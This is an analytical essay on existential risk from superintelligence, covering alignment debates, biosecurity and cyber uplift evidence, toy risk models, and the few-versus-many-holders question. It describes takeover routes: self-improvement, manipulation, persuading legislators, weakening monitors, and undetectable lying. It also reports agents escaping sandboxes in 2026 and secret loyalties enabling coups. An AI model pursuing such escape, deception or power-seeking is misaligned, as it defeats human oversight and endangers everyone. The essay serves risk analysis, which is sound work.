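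The claim that companies will always pay for alignment work is also in some tension with the claim that the people who do it are causing harm. If one researcher turns down the job and the company hires another, AI development goes ahead at much the same speed, so the first researcher would have done little good or harm by taking it. This supports Nielsen's advice to work on something more neglected, but gives much less support to his claim that many individual researchers have made extinction more likely.

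Nielsen's own reasoning implies that companies would also neglect one important kind of alignment. Customers notice immediately if a chatbot insults them, but they cannot tell whether a system behaves well only because it is not yet powerful enough to do otherwise. Most of the people who would benefit from research on that problem are not the company's customers, and they might not benefit for years. Nielsen says that nearly all alignment work serves business goals, but this looks like a large exception.

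### If one system comes to dominate

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's at the Astera Institute, objected that the world might be heading for a singleton, a world order in which a single agency makes the top-level decisions and no rival can challenge it. A superintelligence in that position could prevent anybody else from building an unrestricted system, so its refusals would effectively bind everyone. Almost everything would then depend on its motives, and Byrnes says that in that case alignment really is the goal.

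Nielsen replies in his postscript that he never denied that alignment is a goal. He calls it a subsidiary goal and thinks plenty of people will always be working on it. He also suspects that alignment work has sped up progress towards a singleton while making one less likely, and admits that the issue is very complicated.

This reply does not fully answer Byrnes. The amount of alignment research matters less than whether it has succeeded by the time one system becomes dominant, and even a great deal might not be enough. The reply is stronger if there are many superintelligences, because aligning one does not align the others.

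Byrnes defends alignment, but he has also been pessimistic about a world with many AI systems. In an earlier essay, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argued that good AI systems would often fail to stop bad ones, even if the good ones were very powerful, because attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good systems enough to let them act, and those systems may lack the resources. He thought better cyber security and global coordination were unlikely to solve this. The options he considered feasible would change the world order drastically, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building these systems, or relying on friendly ones that people could no longer correct.

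### Replies on LessWrong

Readers on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed AI risk, raised several other objections to Nielsen's talk. One reader suggested aligning a superintelligence to a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions cannot keep up with. The superintelligence would have to foresee which technologies those were, but people have sometimes done this. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission, and biologists are already warning about mirror bacteria.

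But foresight did not stop people from building the bomb, and Szilard helped to start the project. The principle would also restrain only the systems whose developers adopted it. A developer who left it out could sell a more useful product, at least to customers who wanted the forbidden technologies. The principle is much better suited to a singleton, or to a world in which governments could impose it on everyone.

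The same reader pointed out that AI systems could take over without inventing a new weapon. If companies gave them control of infrastructure and many ordinary robots, the systems could act together and deprive people of what they need to live. Nielsen treats loss of control as a special case of his argument, with superintelligence itself as a kind of recipe for ruin. But a takeover that requires AI to run much of the economy is neither cheap nor easy, so it fits his definition badly. It fits Bostrom's hypothesis better, because that hypothesis places no limit on cost.

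Another reader agreed that superintelligence could be an existential risk whether or not people keep control of it, but thought control was essential to deciding what to do. If people can control it, companies and countries should coordinate its development, but if they can't, they need a different plan, which might be to stop development. This seems right, and it gives even someone who accepts everything else Nielsen says a reason to study alignment, since a government would want to know whether people can control superintelligence before it signs a treaty.

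One reader thought that imperfect defences only delay disaster, while an aligned superintelligence could provide a stable solution. A critic answered that a system capable of this would have to dissolve existing institutions, which would resist. A third participant suggested telling it to preserve those institutions and to intervene only against existential or nearly existential threats. Somebody would still have to decide which threats qualified.

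### Would narrower software become dangerous first?

A LessWrong reader thought that only biotechnology and nanotechnology could plausibly produce a recipe for ruin, unless people are deeply wrong about the laws of physics. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, had already argued in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) that biology will become dangerous before superintelligence arrives. He uses "savant" for software that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few areas, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. He fears that a malicious person could use biological savants to design a germ. In his view, such software must come before superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to excel at biology and nearly everything else.

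He supports this with a simple model. Let N be the number of people or machines able to end civilization, and let P be the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. The median lifetime of civilization in years is then

ln 0.5 / (N × ln(1 − P)) ≈ 0.69 / (N × P).

If 3,000 molecular biologists are able to end civilization and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, civilization's median lifetime is 231 years. A superintelligence exactly as dangerous as one more biologist would shorten this by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median lifetime would be 23 years, and the superintelligence would shorten it by less than seven hours. Sotos concludes that the more people are able to end civilization, the less difference a superintelligence makes.

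The conclusion depends heavily on treating a superintelligence as roughly equal to one biologist. Sotos also considers a much more murderous one, with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilization each year, and calculates that it would equal about 50,000 biologists. Adding it to the original 3,000 would cut the median lifetime from 231 years to about 13, and it would account for well over 90 per cent of the risk.

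Sotos thinks it more likely that 50,000 people will have the ability than that anyone will build such a machine. As a rough guide, he counts about 180,000 people who published at least five articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of destroying civilization, its median lifetime would be 3.8 years. He admits that this part of his essay is speculative. At that rate, civilization would have had only about a 14 per cent chance of lasting from 2015 to 2026, so its survival is evidence against the estimate. Probably far fewer people have the ability, or those who do are much less inclined to use it.

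The model also counts a superintelligence as one more possible attacker but leaves out the people it might help. Nielsen considers those people the main problem. If a superintelligence harmed nobody itself but gave 300,000 more people the ability, each with the same one-in-a-million chance, the median lifetime would drop from 231 years to a little over two years.

Sotos is more convincing when he says that people should not wait for superintelligence before worrying about biology. Precautions against malicious biologists would also leave a hostile superintelligence with fewer ways to attack. But narrow software probably does not have to come first. A general system could become good at biology while it became good at everything else. Evo 2 is a savant in Sotos's sense, but the AI systems that researchers have tested most carefully as helpers for novices are general-purpose language models,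 the kind behind chatbots.

### What researchers have measured in biology

Language models now outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Those tests do not show whether a beginner can follow a model's advice with real equipment. Most earlier laboratory studies of this question were brief or had ten or fewer participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices, some of whom had access to mid-2025 AI models. The tasks resembled parts of a workflow used in virus research. The researchers registered their plan in advance and had the results judged independently.

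On the main measure, 5.2 per cent of the novices with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it, or roughly four people compared with five if the groups were about equal in size. The difference was not statistically significant, but the novices with AI made modestly better progress on some of the intermediate steps.

*BioTIER* (2026), which tests how reliably AI models refuse dangerous biological requests, notes that the trial had limited statistical power because so many people in both groups failed. By a rough calculation, if AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about three times in four.

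The trial is therefore good evidence that chatbots from mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they gave no help at all. We can also infer little from it about what a superintelligence could do, since one might be a far better teacher or might operate the laboratory equipment itself. On the other hand, the tasks covered only parts of a workflow, and someone who completed them would still be far from having a weapon.

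Newer results come from work on computers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, describes a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet across eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks. The review also reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and at some laboratory-automation tasks.

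So far, AI seems to have helped beginners much more with finding answers than with doing laboratory work by hand. This fits the idea that physical work will slow a superintelligence down. But the result on laboratory automation suggests that this limit may not last, because a robot given good instructions could do the physical work instead of a beginner. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet, so nobody knows whether the gap has narrowed.

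Complete beginners may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology could gain more from AI than beginners do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. People with this training far outnumber specialists in dangerous germs. If AI could raise that larger group to the specialists' level, screening laboratory staff would be much less useful.

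### Progress in cyber security

Breaking into computers requires very little physical work, so cyber security shows more clearly how fast AI can improve when laboratory work does not slow it down. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, judged by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. For leading models, this length has been doubling in less than a year. If it doubled every six months, a model that could reliably do one-hour tasks would be able to do tasks that take a 40-hour week in about 32 months.

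METR's tests are not specifically about hacking, and the trend in task length may not continue. Even if it does, a model that can do a week of skilled work is not a superintelligence, and the doubling time is no basis for predicting when one will arrive.

AI agents escaped from OpenAI's sandboxes by finding previously unknown flaws, which shows that AI can already do some of an attacker's work. But even a very damaging break-in is far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

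The results in both fields mostly concern tasks that experts can already do. They support the claim that AI reduces the skill an attacker needs, though the support is much stronger for work on a computer than for work in a laboratory. Nobody is running a trial of Nielsen's more alarming claim, that superintelligence would uncover destructive technologies no expert has thought of.

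## Why the danger depends on the world as well as the system

An AI agent that excels at finding software flaws can do little damage if nobody connects it to a network. People who think about superintelligence disagree about how reassuring this is.

The boldest claim is that a system's level of intelligence determines how dangerous it is, because a sufficiently intelligent system would obtain whatever else it needed. A more moderate claim is that intelligence matters, but much of the outcome depends on the world the system is deployed in, meaning who holds it and its rivals, what it can reach, and what defences and institutions exist. Some sceptics come close to claiming that intelligence hardly matters and that nearly all the danger comes from what people do with a system.

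A government would see little point in protecting power stations from a superintelligence if it believed the boldest claim about the power of intelligence, but if it thought intelligence hardly mattered, it would protect them and let developers continue their work.

### The case that intelligence is enough

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a system far enough ahead of its rivals in intelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Benthall, *Don't Fear the Reaper*, 2015).

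Whatever a system's goal is, it can usually achieve it more easily if it stays in existence, acquires resources and becomes more intelligent. It therefore has a reason to improve itself, and each improvement may make it better at finding the next. Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that such a system might have: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. It could use these to make up for whatever it lacked at the start, for example by hacking into other computers or by using money and manipulation to get human helpers. According to the Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Bostrom also imagines that it would plan well enough to avoid attempting any takeover that people might detect and stop.

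Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on AI risk, defend a similar view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They don't expect any developer to keep a powerful AI isolated, although sceptics used to tell them that nobody would be foolish enough to let one out of a sealed box. In an online supplement to the book, *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, they agree that developers could easily isolate an AI by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them, but they say the AI would then be useless.

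Another supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, addresses the objection that software can't act in the physical world. Companies may put AI systems in charge of fleets of robots, and the longer superintelligence takes to arrive, the more robots there will be. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might not need robots, and that a couple of human assistants with access to a biological laboratory could be enough.

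The buried computer shows that intelligence alone cannot determine the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares are in effect arguing that a superintelligence would be disastrous in any world where people got some use out of it. This is partly a prediction about people, and a plausible one. Even the two assistants and their laboratory have to come from the world, though it would be very hard to build a world where they were reliably unavailable.

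The weaker part of the case is the step from having a superpower to having enough of it to succeed. A system could be more persuasive than any human and still fail to persuade one particular guard. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, warns against equating "better than human" with "arbitrarily capable". Defining superintelligence as the ability to overcome every obstacle makes it unstoppable by definition, but doesn't show that anybody could build it.

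### What a model doesn't know about its user

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that asking whether an AI model is safe usually makes no sense without specifying where and how people will use it.

One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks somebody into opening a harmful link. The email itself may be ordinary, such as a reminder about a deadline. All the harm is on the linked web page, which is never shown to the model. A developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails, so the best protection is software that scans incoming messages and blocks known harmful links.

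They find the same difficulty with disinformation. Even a model that never wrote anything false could summarize true news stories for someone who wanted to present them misleadingly. They cite vaccine hesitancy research that found true but misleading material on social media had 50 times as much effect as false material. They think biology is similar, because most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is about ordinary laboratory technique.

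They therefore want developers and governments to put most defences against misuse outside the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can review hundreds of queries from one account and learn much more about the user's purpose than it could from any single request.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it is worth training models to refuse to produce them. They also say that their essay is mainly about misuse and that its argument applies less strongly to other failures, such as accidents. The argument applies least to a system with goals of its own. A model that helps with a phishing attack lacks information about its user, but a superintelligence trying to deceive its developers would know it was doing so.

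Even for misuse, the title overstates the case. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose between them. For example, refusing to design a pandemic germ belongs in the model, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask for one.

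Nielsen says that safety, including that of a superintelligence, is a property of a system in a particular environment, just as preventing fires takes more than making safe matches. But he adds that, depending on which recipes for ruin exist, a superintelligence may be safe in few or no environments. So one can accept that safety depends on the environment and still think that every realistic environment is too dangerous.

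### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that the words "intelligence" and "superintelligence" conflate capability, which is roughly what a system can do, with power, which is how much it can change the world around it. They say that separating the two undermines the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect people and organizations to keep most of the control, and more and more jobs to consist of directing AI systems.

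According to a summary of the essay, the reason to doubt that intelligence leads directly to power is that humans owe their own power to tools. This is a good point, since people 50,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today but could not have drained a marsh or wiped out smallpox. Carlsmith, who is far more worried about AI, notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. He also thinks a single human without education or help might well fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

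Early humans had to invent every tool from scratch, whereas a superintelligence would enter a world that already had computer networks, rented computing power, automated factories and banks that accept instructions by email. If tools turn intelligence into power, a superintelligence would have much less work to do than early humans did to gain power, which makes their example less reassuring.

Great power also doesn't always lead to a takeover. The US Department of Defense has enormous power, but Nielsen points out that the United States has never had a military coup. He suggests that understanding why might help people govern powerful AI. Part of the reason is probably that officers share most of their values with the people they would have to overthrow, but nobody can assume that a superintelligence would.

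Narayanan and Kapoor also reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI improves extremely rapidly, so they see no need to look further ahead than their essay does. If they are right, institutions will have time to adjust, and much of their optimism is reasonable. Someone who expects a fast takeoff will find little in the essay to change their mind about what would happen after one. Another of their premises, quoted in the critical post *AI is Not Normal Technology*, is that AI is not an agent in determining its own future. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares worry about systems that would be such agents.

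The level of intelligence probably still matters a good deal, and none of these writers quite says otherwise. Carlsmith gives the example of a contractor called Bob, who wants money for himself. His employer pays him, keeps him out of the company bank account and relies on the law to discourage theft, and this works. If Bob were a much better hacker, he might get into the account without anybody noticing, even though nothing about the company had changed.

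Real AI systems have changed in the same way. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that openly available models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws. Two years later, OpenAI's agents were finding previously unknown flaws in the sandboxes built to hold them. The risk in a given setting therefore has to be measured again as models improve.

### Can a system make itself more intelligent?

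The argument that intelligence is enough relies on a system being able to improve itself quickly. Benthall tests this with a formula of Bostrom's, in which the growth of intelligence I depends on the effort O that goes into improving it and on "recalcitrance" R, meaning how strongly it resists improvement:

dI/dt = O / R.

Suppose the system contributes effort αI in proportion to its intelligence I, outside researchers contribute a fixed amount β, and recalcitrance stays constant at k. Then dI/dt = (αI + β)/k, and intelligence grows exponentially. But improvement may get harder as the easy discoveries run out. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth eventually becomes nearly linear. For example, a system that starts at an intelligence of 1, with no outside help and with α and k both equal to 1, reaches about 22,000 after ten units of time. If its recalcitrance always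 equals its intelligence instead, it reaches only 11.

Benthall then asks how a system could get better at prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. He treats the system as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with prior beliefs and revises them by the rules of probability as data arrive. It could calculate more accurately, until its calculations are exact, and faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently improve its prior beliefs without learning something, because they are by definition what it believes before seeing any data. That leaves better hardware and better data, and how hard those are to get depends on the environment as well as the system.

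He concludes that an intelligence explosion through self-modification alone is very unlikely. He expects many systems to compete for resources, and thinks regulators of computing hardware and data storage may matter more than the people who design algorithms. But he acknowledges that the argument is not decisive.

There are two reasons to doubt that limits on accuracy and speed, or the need for outside resources, will soon stop AI systems from improving. First, those limits may be far off. Present systems are nowhere near perfect Bayesian reasoners, so a better algorithm could get a great deal more out of the same data and chips. Second, AI companies compete to give their systems more hardware and data, so a system that needed people to buy it chips would not have to wait long.

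Benthall's argument is still useful against the idea that a program could become superintelligent overnight on a single computer. Self-improvement would probably leave traces that governments could watch for, such as large purchases of chips or unusual use of data centres. Steady growth could still lead to superintelligence, but people would have more time to respond.

### Which parts of the argument concern the world

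Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, broke the argument for existential risk from AI into six premises and gave each a probability. Dividing the argument this way makes it easier to see which parts concern the system and which concern its surroundings.

His argument is about systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would do for them. A system could meet this description without being a superintelligence. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

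| Premise | What it mainly concerns | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 people can build such systems at an affordable cost | The system | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | The world | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that would | Both | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | Both | 65% |
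| 5 and 6. This permanently disempowers nearly everyone, and that is an existential catastrophe | Both, plus a judgement of value | About 37% |

In 2021 Carlsmith put the total at about 5 per cent. The last figure in the table is derived from that total and covers the final two premises together. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 per cent. He also called his numbers unstable and warned against relying on them heavily. Someone who now regards the first two premises as settled, but keeps the rest of his original figures, would get about 10 per cent.

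Carlsmith's third premise depends on a system's surroundings as well as its engineering, because it concerns whether the system would seek power in the circumstances it will actually meet. Developers therefore don't have to ensure that it would never seek power under any circumstances, which would be harder. They could give it better goals, narrower abilities or a more restricted environment. They can restrict its options, for instance by keeping it off the internet, or its incentives, by making sure that it would be caught seeking power and end up worse off. Both kinds of restriction have to get stronger as the system becomes more capable.

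A dangerous system also has to get out into the world, and Carlsmith asks why anybody would let it. He imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees more intelligent than people and keep them in a laboratory. They don't care about humans, but they will design vaccines and military strategies in return for food and entertainment. Then a new pandemic starts. Some people will want to use the chimpanzees to stop it, others will want to use them to win an election, and anyone who refuses will fall behind. Each use gives the chimpanzees a little more influence, even if everybody knows the danger. This supports what Yudkowsky and Soares say about keeping AI in a box. A system might also escape during testing, which Carlsmith calls "unintentional deployment".

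Early failures could serve as what Carlsmith calls warning shots, since a weak system that lies or breaks out of its test environment is easy to correct and gives people time to look for a remedy. But they may choose a bad one. Punishing a system for lying could teach it to tell only lies that nobody will detect. More capable systems will also make fewer obvious mistakes, so the warnings could stop while the problem remains. And people can ignore a warning for a long time. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and emissions were still a problem when Carlsmith wrote.

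He is more hopeful about what people do after a real disaster. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build far fewer reactors, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans. A frightening AI failure could similarly lead to recalls, new laws or an international ban. His figures imply that humanity would more likely than not avoid an existential catastrophe even after $1 trillion of damage.

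A system that tried to take power would also face practical obstacles. It might need computing power, which is in high demand, and factories that make advanced chips cost billions of dollars. Large projects are hard to hide. These obstacles depend on the state of the world, and some get smaller as companies automate more of the economy.

### A toy model

A simple calculation shows how a system and its surroundings could combine to produce a risk. The numbers in it are invented. For a single system,

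risk = P(harm attempted) × P(means obtained) × P(not stopped).

The second probability is conditional on the system having attempted harm, and the third is conditional on it also having obtained the means, such as money, weapons, computers or human helpers.

The same system has a 10 per cent chance of attempting harm in each of two worlds. In the open world, laboratories are careless and defences are poor. In the guarded world, developers restrict what the system can reach, and someone monitors it.

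- Open world: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072, or 7.2 per cent.
- Guarded world: 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent.

The guards make the risk 36 times smaller without any change to the system. Now suppose the system becomes so capable that its chance of obtaining the means and its chance of not being stopped are both 0.99 in either world. The risk in both worlds is then 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 9.8 per cent. The guards no longer make any difference, and people can reduce the risk only by making the system less likely to attempt harm or by not building it.

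The two worlds need not converge suddenly. Suppose that a gain in capability multiplies the system's odds of obtaining the means, and its odds of not being stopped, by the same number. (A probability of 0.2 is the same as odds of 1 to 4, so multiplying the odds by ten gives 10 to 4, or a probability of 0.71.)

| Odds multiplied by | Risk in the open world | Risk in the guarded world |
|---|---|---|
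| 1 | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 8.8% |

The guarded world is still much safer after the first tenfold increase, but it has lost most of its original advantage. After the second, the guards hardly help.

The main disagreement is whether real systems would reach that point. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would be far beyond it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that capability turns into power so easily. Nobody has measured how the odds change with capability, and the effect could be very different for different obstacles. A cleverer system might get through every password in a company and still have to wait for a chip factory. Defences could also improve, particularly if people use AI to strengthen them, so the odds would depend on whether defence can keep pace with attack.

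The model gives different results when the danger is a malicious person with an obedient system. Someone in the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly attempt harm, so the probability of an attempt is close to 1. The risk is then 72 per cent in the open world and 2 per cent in the guarded world. Alignment doesn't reduce these figures unless it makes the system refuse, so the main ways to reduce the risk of misuse are controlling access and stopping attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for misuse.

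The model covers one system and one kind of attempt, and leaves out how many parties hold such systems. It also uses the same chance that a system attempts harm in both worlds. In practice, a race between developers could raise that chance by leaving less time for testing, and a high likelihood of getting caught could lower it.

### Agents that got out in 2026

In 2026, agents from several AI laboratories reached outside systems after people had misconfigured the test environments. One was an OpenAI research model that got onto the internet in September.

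Both the world and the system contributed to these incidents. The same agents would probably have stayed inside their environments if those had been set up properly. Much less capable agents would probably not have noticed the gaps or known how to use them, so a laboratory could have made the same mistakes five years earlier without any consequences.

The toy model's 20 per cent chance of obtaining the means in the guarded world may be too low, because the incidents happened at companies that employ experts in AI safety and have strong reasons to avoid embarrassment. People did discover these incidents and could correct the mistakes, but the list would not include an escape that nobody noticed.

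The agents in these cases took an easy way out of their environments, and nobody learned what they would have done without it, so the cases don't show whether a superintelligence would break out of a well-configured environment. OpenAI's deliberate break-out exercise is more informative because it suggests that removing known mistakes is not enough, although an agent that can find a flaw can also help repair it.

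An agent may use an open gap to reach an outside system because this helps with its assigned task, without wanting power. Access is therefore a reason to worry even if the agent has no lasting goals, but the agent's use of the gap is weak evidence about what it would do with much more power.

### When the system changes the world around it

The main objection to attributing the danger partly to the system and partly to the world is that a superintelligence would change the world it entered. A world that was guarded at first might not stay that way, because the system could persuade legislators to relax the rules, make itself too useful to restrict, or quietly weaken the organizations that were supposed to watch it.

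People would probably help a superintelligence gain power by handing control to it. Nielsen notes that the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if an attack killed its leaders. Financial firms let algorithms trade for them, which contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. Nielsen also doubts that people could easily switch off a superintelligence that was causing trouble. Facebook and X would be very difficult to turn off even if everyone agreed that they did more harm than good, because so many people and businesses depend on them.

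This is a serious objection to the view that good conditions at the start would guarantee a good outcome. But changing the world takes time, and people may notice while the system is doing it. Suppose a hostile system in an open world needs 24 months to put itself beyond human control, and each month there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody discovers and stops it. It then has about a 29 per cent chance of succeeding. In a guarded world it might need 36 months and face a 10 per cent chance of being discovered and stopped each month, which would reduce its chance of success to about 2 per cent.

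If the system works ten times as fast, it needs only 2.4 months in the open world and 3.6 in the guarded one. With the same monthly chance of discovery, it succeeds 88 per cent of the time in the open world and 68 per cent in the guarded one. The extra speed removes most, but not all, of the protection. These numbers are also invented, but they show why people tend to care more about the system if they expect a fast takeoff and more about institutions if they expect a slow one.

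Carlsmith adds that when AI is improving very rapidly, a lead of a few months gives a much larger advantage than it would if progress were slower. So the speed of progress affects both how long people have to react and how strong an opponent they face. He doesn't think disaster requires a fast takeoff, because systems could also take power gradually while people failed to fix a problem they could see. But he thinks slower progress would give people more experience with failures before they became irreversible.

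Conditions at the start also affect whether anybody builds a hostile superintelligence. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, says that the outcome depends on the nature of the technology, the choices its developers make and the world in which they make them. Developers make those choices before the system has any influence, and a race can lead them to choose worse. Even if a superintelligence could eventually defeat any guard, the world in which it was built would have strongly influenced its goals.

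## Is it safer for few or many to hold superintelligence?

A superintelligence could belong to one government, to a few companies or to anyone with a good enough computer. The more people have it, the more likely somebody will misuse it. But if only a few people have it, they may be able to use it to take control of everyone else.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) begin *Superintelligence Strategy* by warning that AI could upset the balance of power between states. They also warn that rogue actors would find it easier to cause a catastrophe if capable AI hackers and virologists became widely available.

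### More holders, more misuse

Suppose that n parties each hold a superintelligence, and that each has the same independent chance p of misusing it disastrously. The chance that at least one of them does so is

P(at least one misuse) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1 per cent, this comes to about 5 per cent for five holders and 63 per cent for 100. The real increase could be steeper, because a government that wanted to limit the number would presumably exclude the least trustworthy parties first. It is also unclear who counts as a holder. A company that rents its system to a million customers is a single holder if it can reliably refuse dangerous requests, but if it can't, there are closer to a million holders.

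Having many holders of superintelligence could be dangerous even if none of them is malicious. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider people who all want what is best for everyone, but who can each act alone in a way that affects all the others. Each person estimates the value of the action with some random error. If the action is in fact a bad idea, most of them may see that, but anyone who overestimates its value enough will go ahead anyway. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. For example, in 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and had chosen not to, but their restraint did not protect the farmland that the rabbits later destroyed.

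In one of their examples, the action has a true value of −1, and people's errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one person thinks so is about 50 per cent with four people and 97 per cent with twenty. If twenty laboratories could each let a superintelligence redesign itself, the most optimistic of them would in effect decide for everybody.

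Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, for instance by holding a vote and accepting the result. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused certain genetic engineering experiments until they could discuss the dangers. They agreed on guidelines at a conference in February 1975.

Where people can't communicate, each can demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, someone who knows that three others could also act should go ahead only if his estimate of the action's value is a full standard deviation above zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people often wrongly think the curse afflicts all agents, however they reason.

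AI laboratories would find this advice hard to follow. In the model, everyone cares only about the common good, but a laboratory may also profit greatly from going ahead, which gives it an incentive to believe its own optimistic estimates.

Some people think the advice is wrong in any case. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that much of what people now consider progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. The record of past mavericks is also a poor guide to superintelligence, because other people usually survived the mavericks' mistakes and could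 learn from them.

Getting every holder to stop is also harder when there are many. If each laboratory is independently 90 per cent likely to join a pause, there is a 73 per cent chance that three laboratories all join but only a 35 per cent chance that ten do. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same curse in reverse, and compare it to the United Nations Security Council veto, which lets any one of five countries block a resolution.

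### Fewer holders, easier coups

Restricting superintelligence to a few holders would reduce these risks but give those few a great deal of power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of an established democracy.

Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power has needed a lot of help. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to run the ministries, and most other people have to keep going to work. Any of these groups can refuse. The plotters of August 1991 held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

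AI could let one person or a small group seize power without help from many others. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to her. Military robots running those systems could then pass their security tests, be bought by the armed forces, and later take part in a coup. Or a few senior people in a company or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves, and use the systems' superhuman skill at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking to gain power until nobody could stop them.

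AI would also make it easier for plotters to keep a secret. The more people who know a secret, the more likely it is to leak, which made Szilard's secret so hard to keep in Bostrom's story and also protects democracies from conspiracies. A plot that needed 300 people, each with a 1 per cent chance of talking, would have a 95 per cent chance of leaking. If AI systems that never talked did the work of 297 of them, that chance would fall to 3 per cent.

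The ruler Bostrom imagines, with an AI police force and robot workers, would no longer need his population, but he would usually be too secure and too rich to have much reason to kill it. This makes mass killing less of a worry, but it does much less to rule out tyranny, because he could easily feed his subjects and still refuse to let them choose his successor.

A coup in which nobody died would not count as the devastation of civilization, but it could be an existential catastrophe if the resulting regime ruled the whole world forever. Bostrom warns that a world government captured by a harmful ideology or special interest might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. National dictatorships have usually faced foreign rivals, and their leaders have usually died or lost the army's support eventually. A worldwide regime defended by AI might have none of these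 problems.

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to make and enforce rules against using their systems for coups, check the systems for secret loyalties, and share access to the best ones with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier.

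An AI system that refused to take part in a coup would do what the soldiers did in 1991. But whoever controls its training might be able to remove the refusal, whereas a president can't retrain an army overnight. A rule for when to refuse would also be hard to write. In a real constitutional crisis both sides may claim to be defending the law, and an AI system that decided which of them was right would have a lot of political power. Buying AI systems from several suppliers seems more dependable, since a plotter would have to corrupt all of them, but it would not help much if all the systems obeyed the same president.

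A commenter on the LessWrong page for *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that a human coup would make it easier for misaligned AI to take over. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems in order to seize power, and could not easily use other people to monitor those systems. So a sole holder of superintelligence who intended to rule the world might end up giving control to a misaligned AI.

### A toy sum

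The two dangers can be combined in a simple formula. Let p again be each holder's chance of misusing the system disastrously, and let c be the chance that a sole holder would seize power. Suppose that the risk of a seizure falls in proportion to the number of holders. Then

risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ + c/n.

If p is 0.2 per cent and c is 10 per cent, both of which are invented figures, the risk is about 10 per cent with one holder, 3 per cent with seven and 18 per cent with 100. (Adding the two parts slightly overstates the total, because both disasters could happen.)

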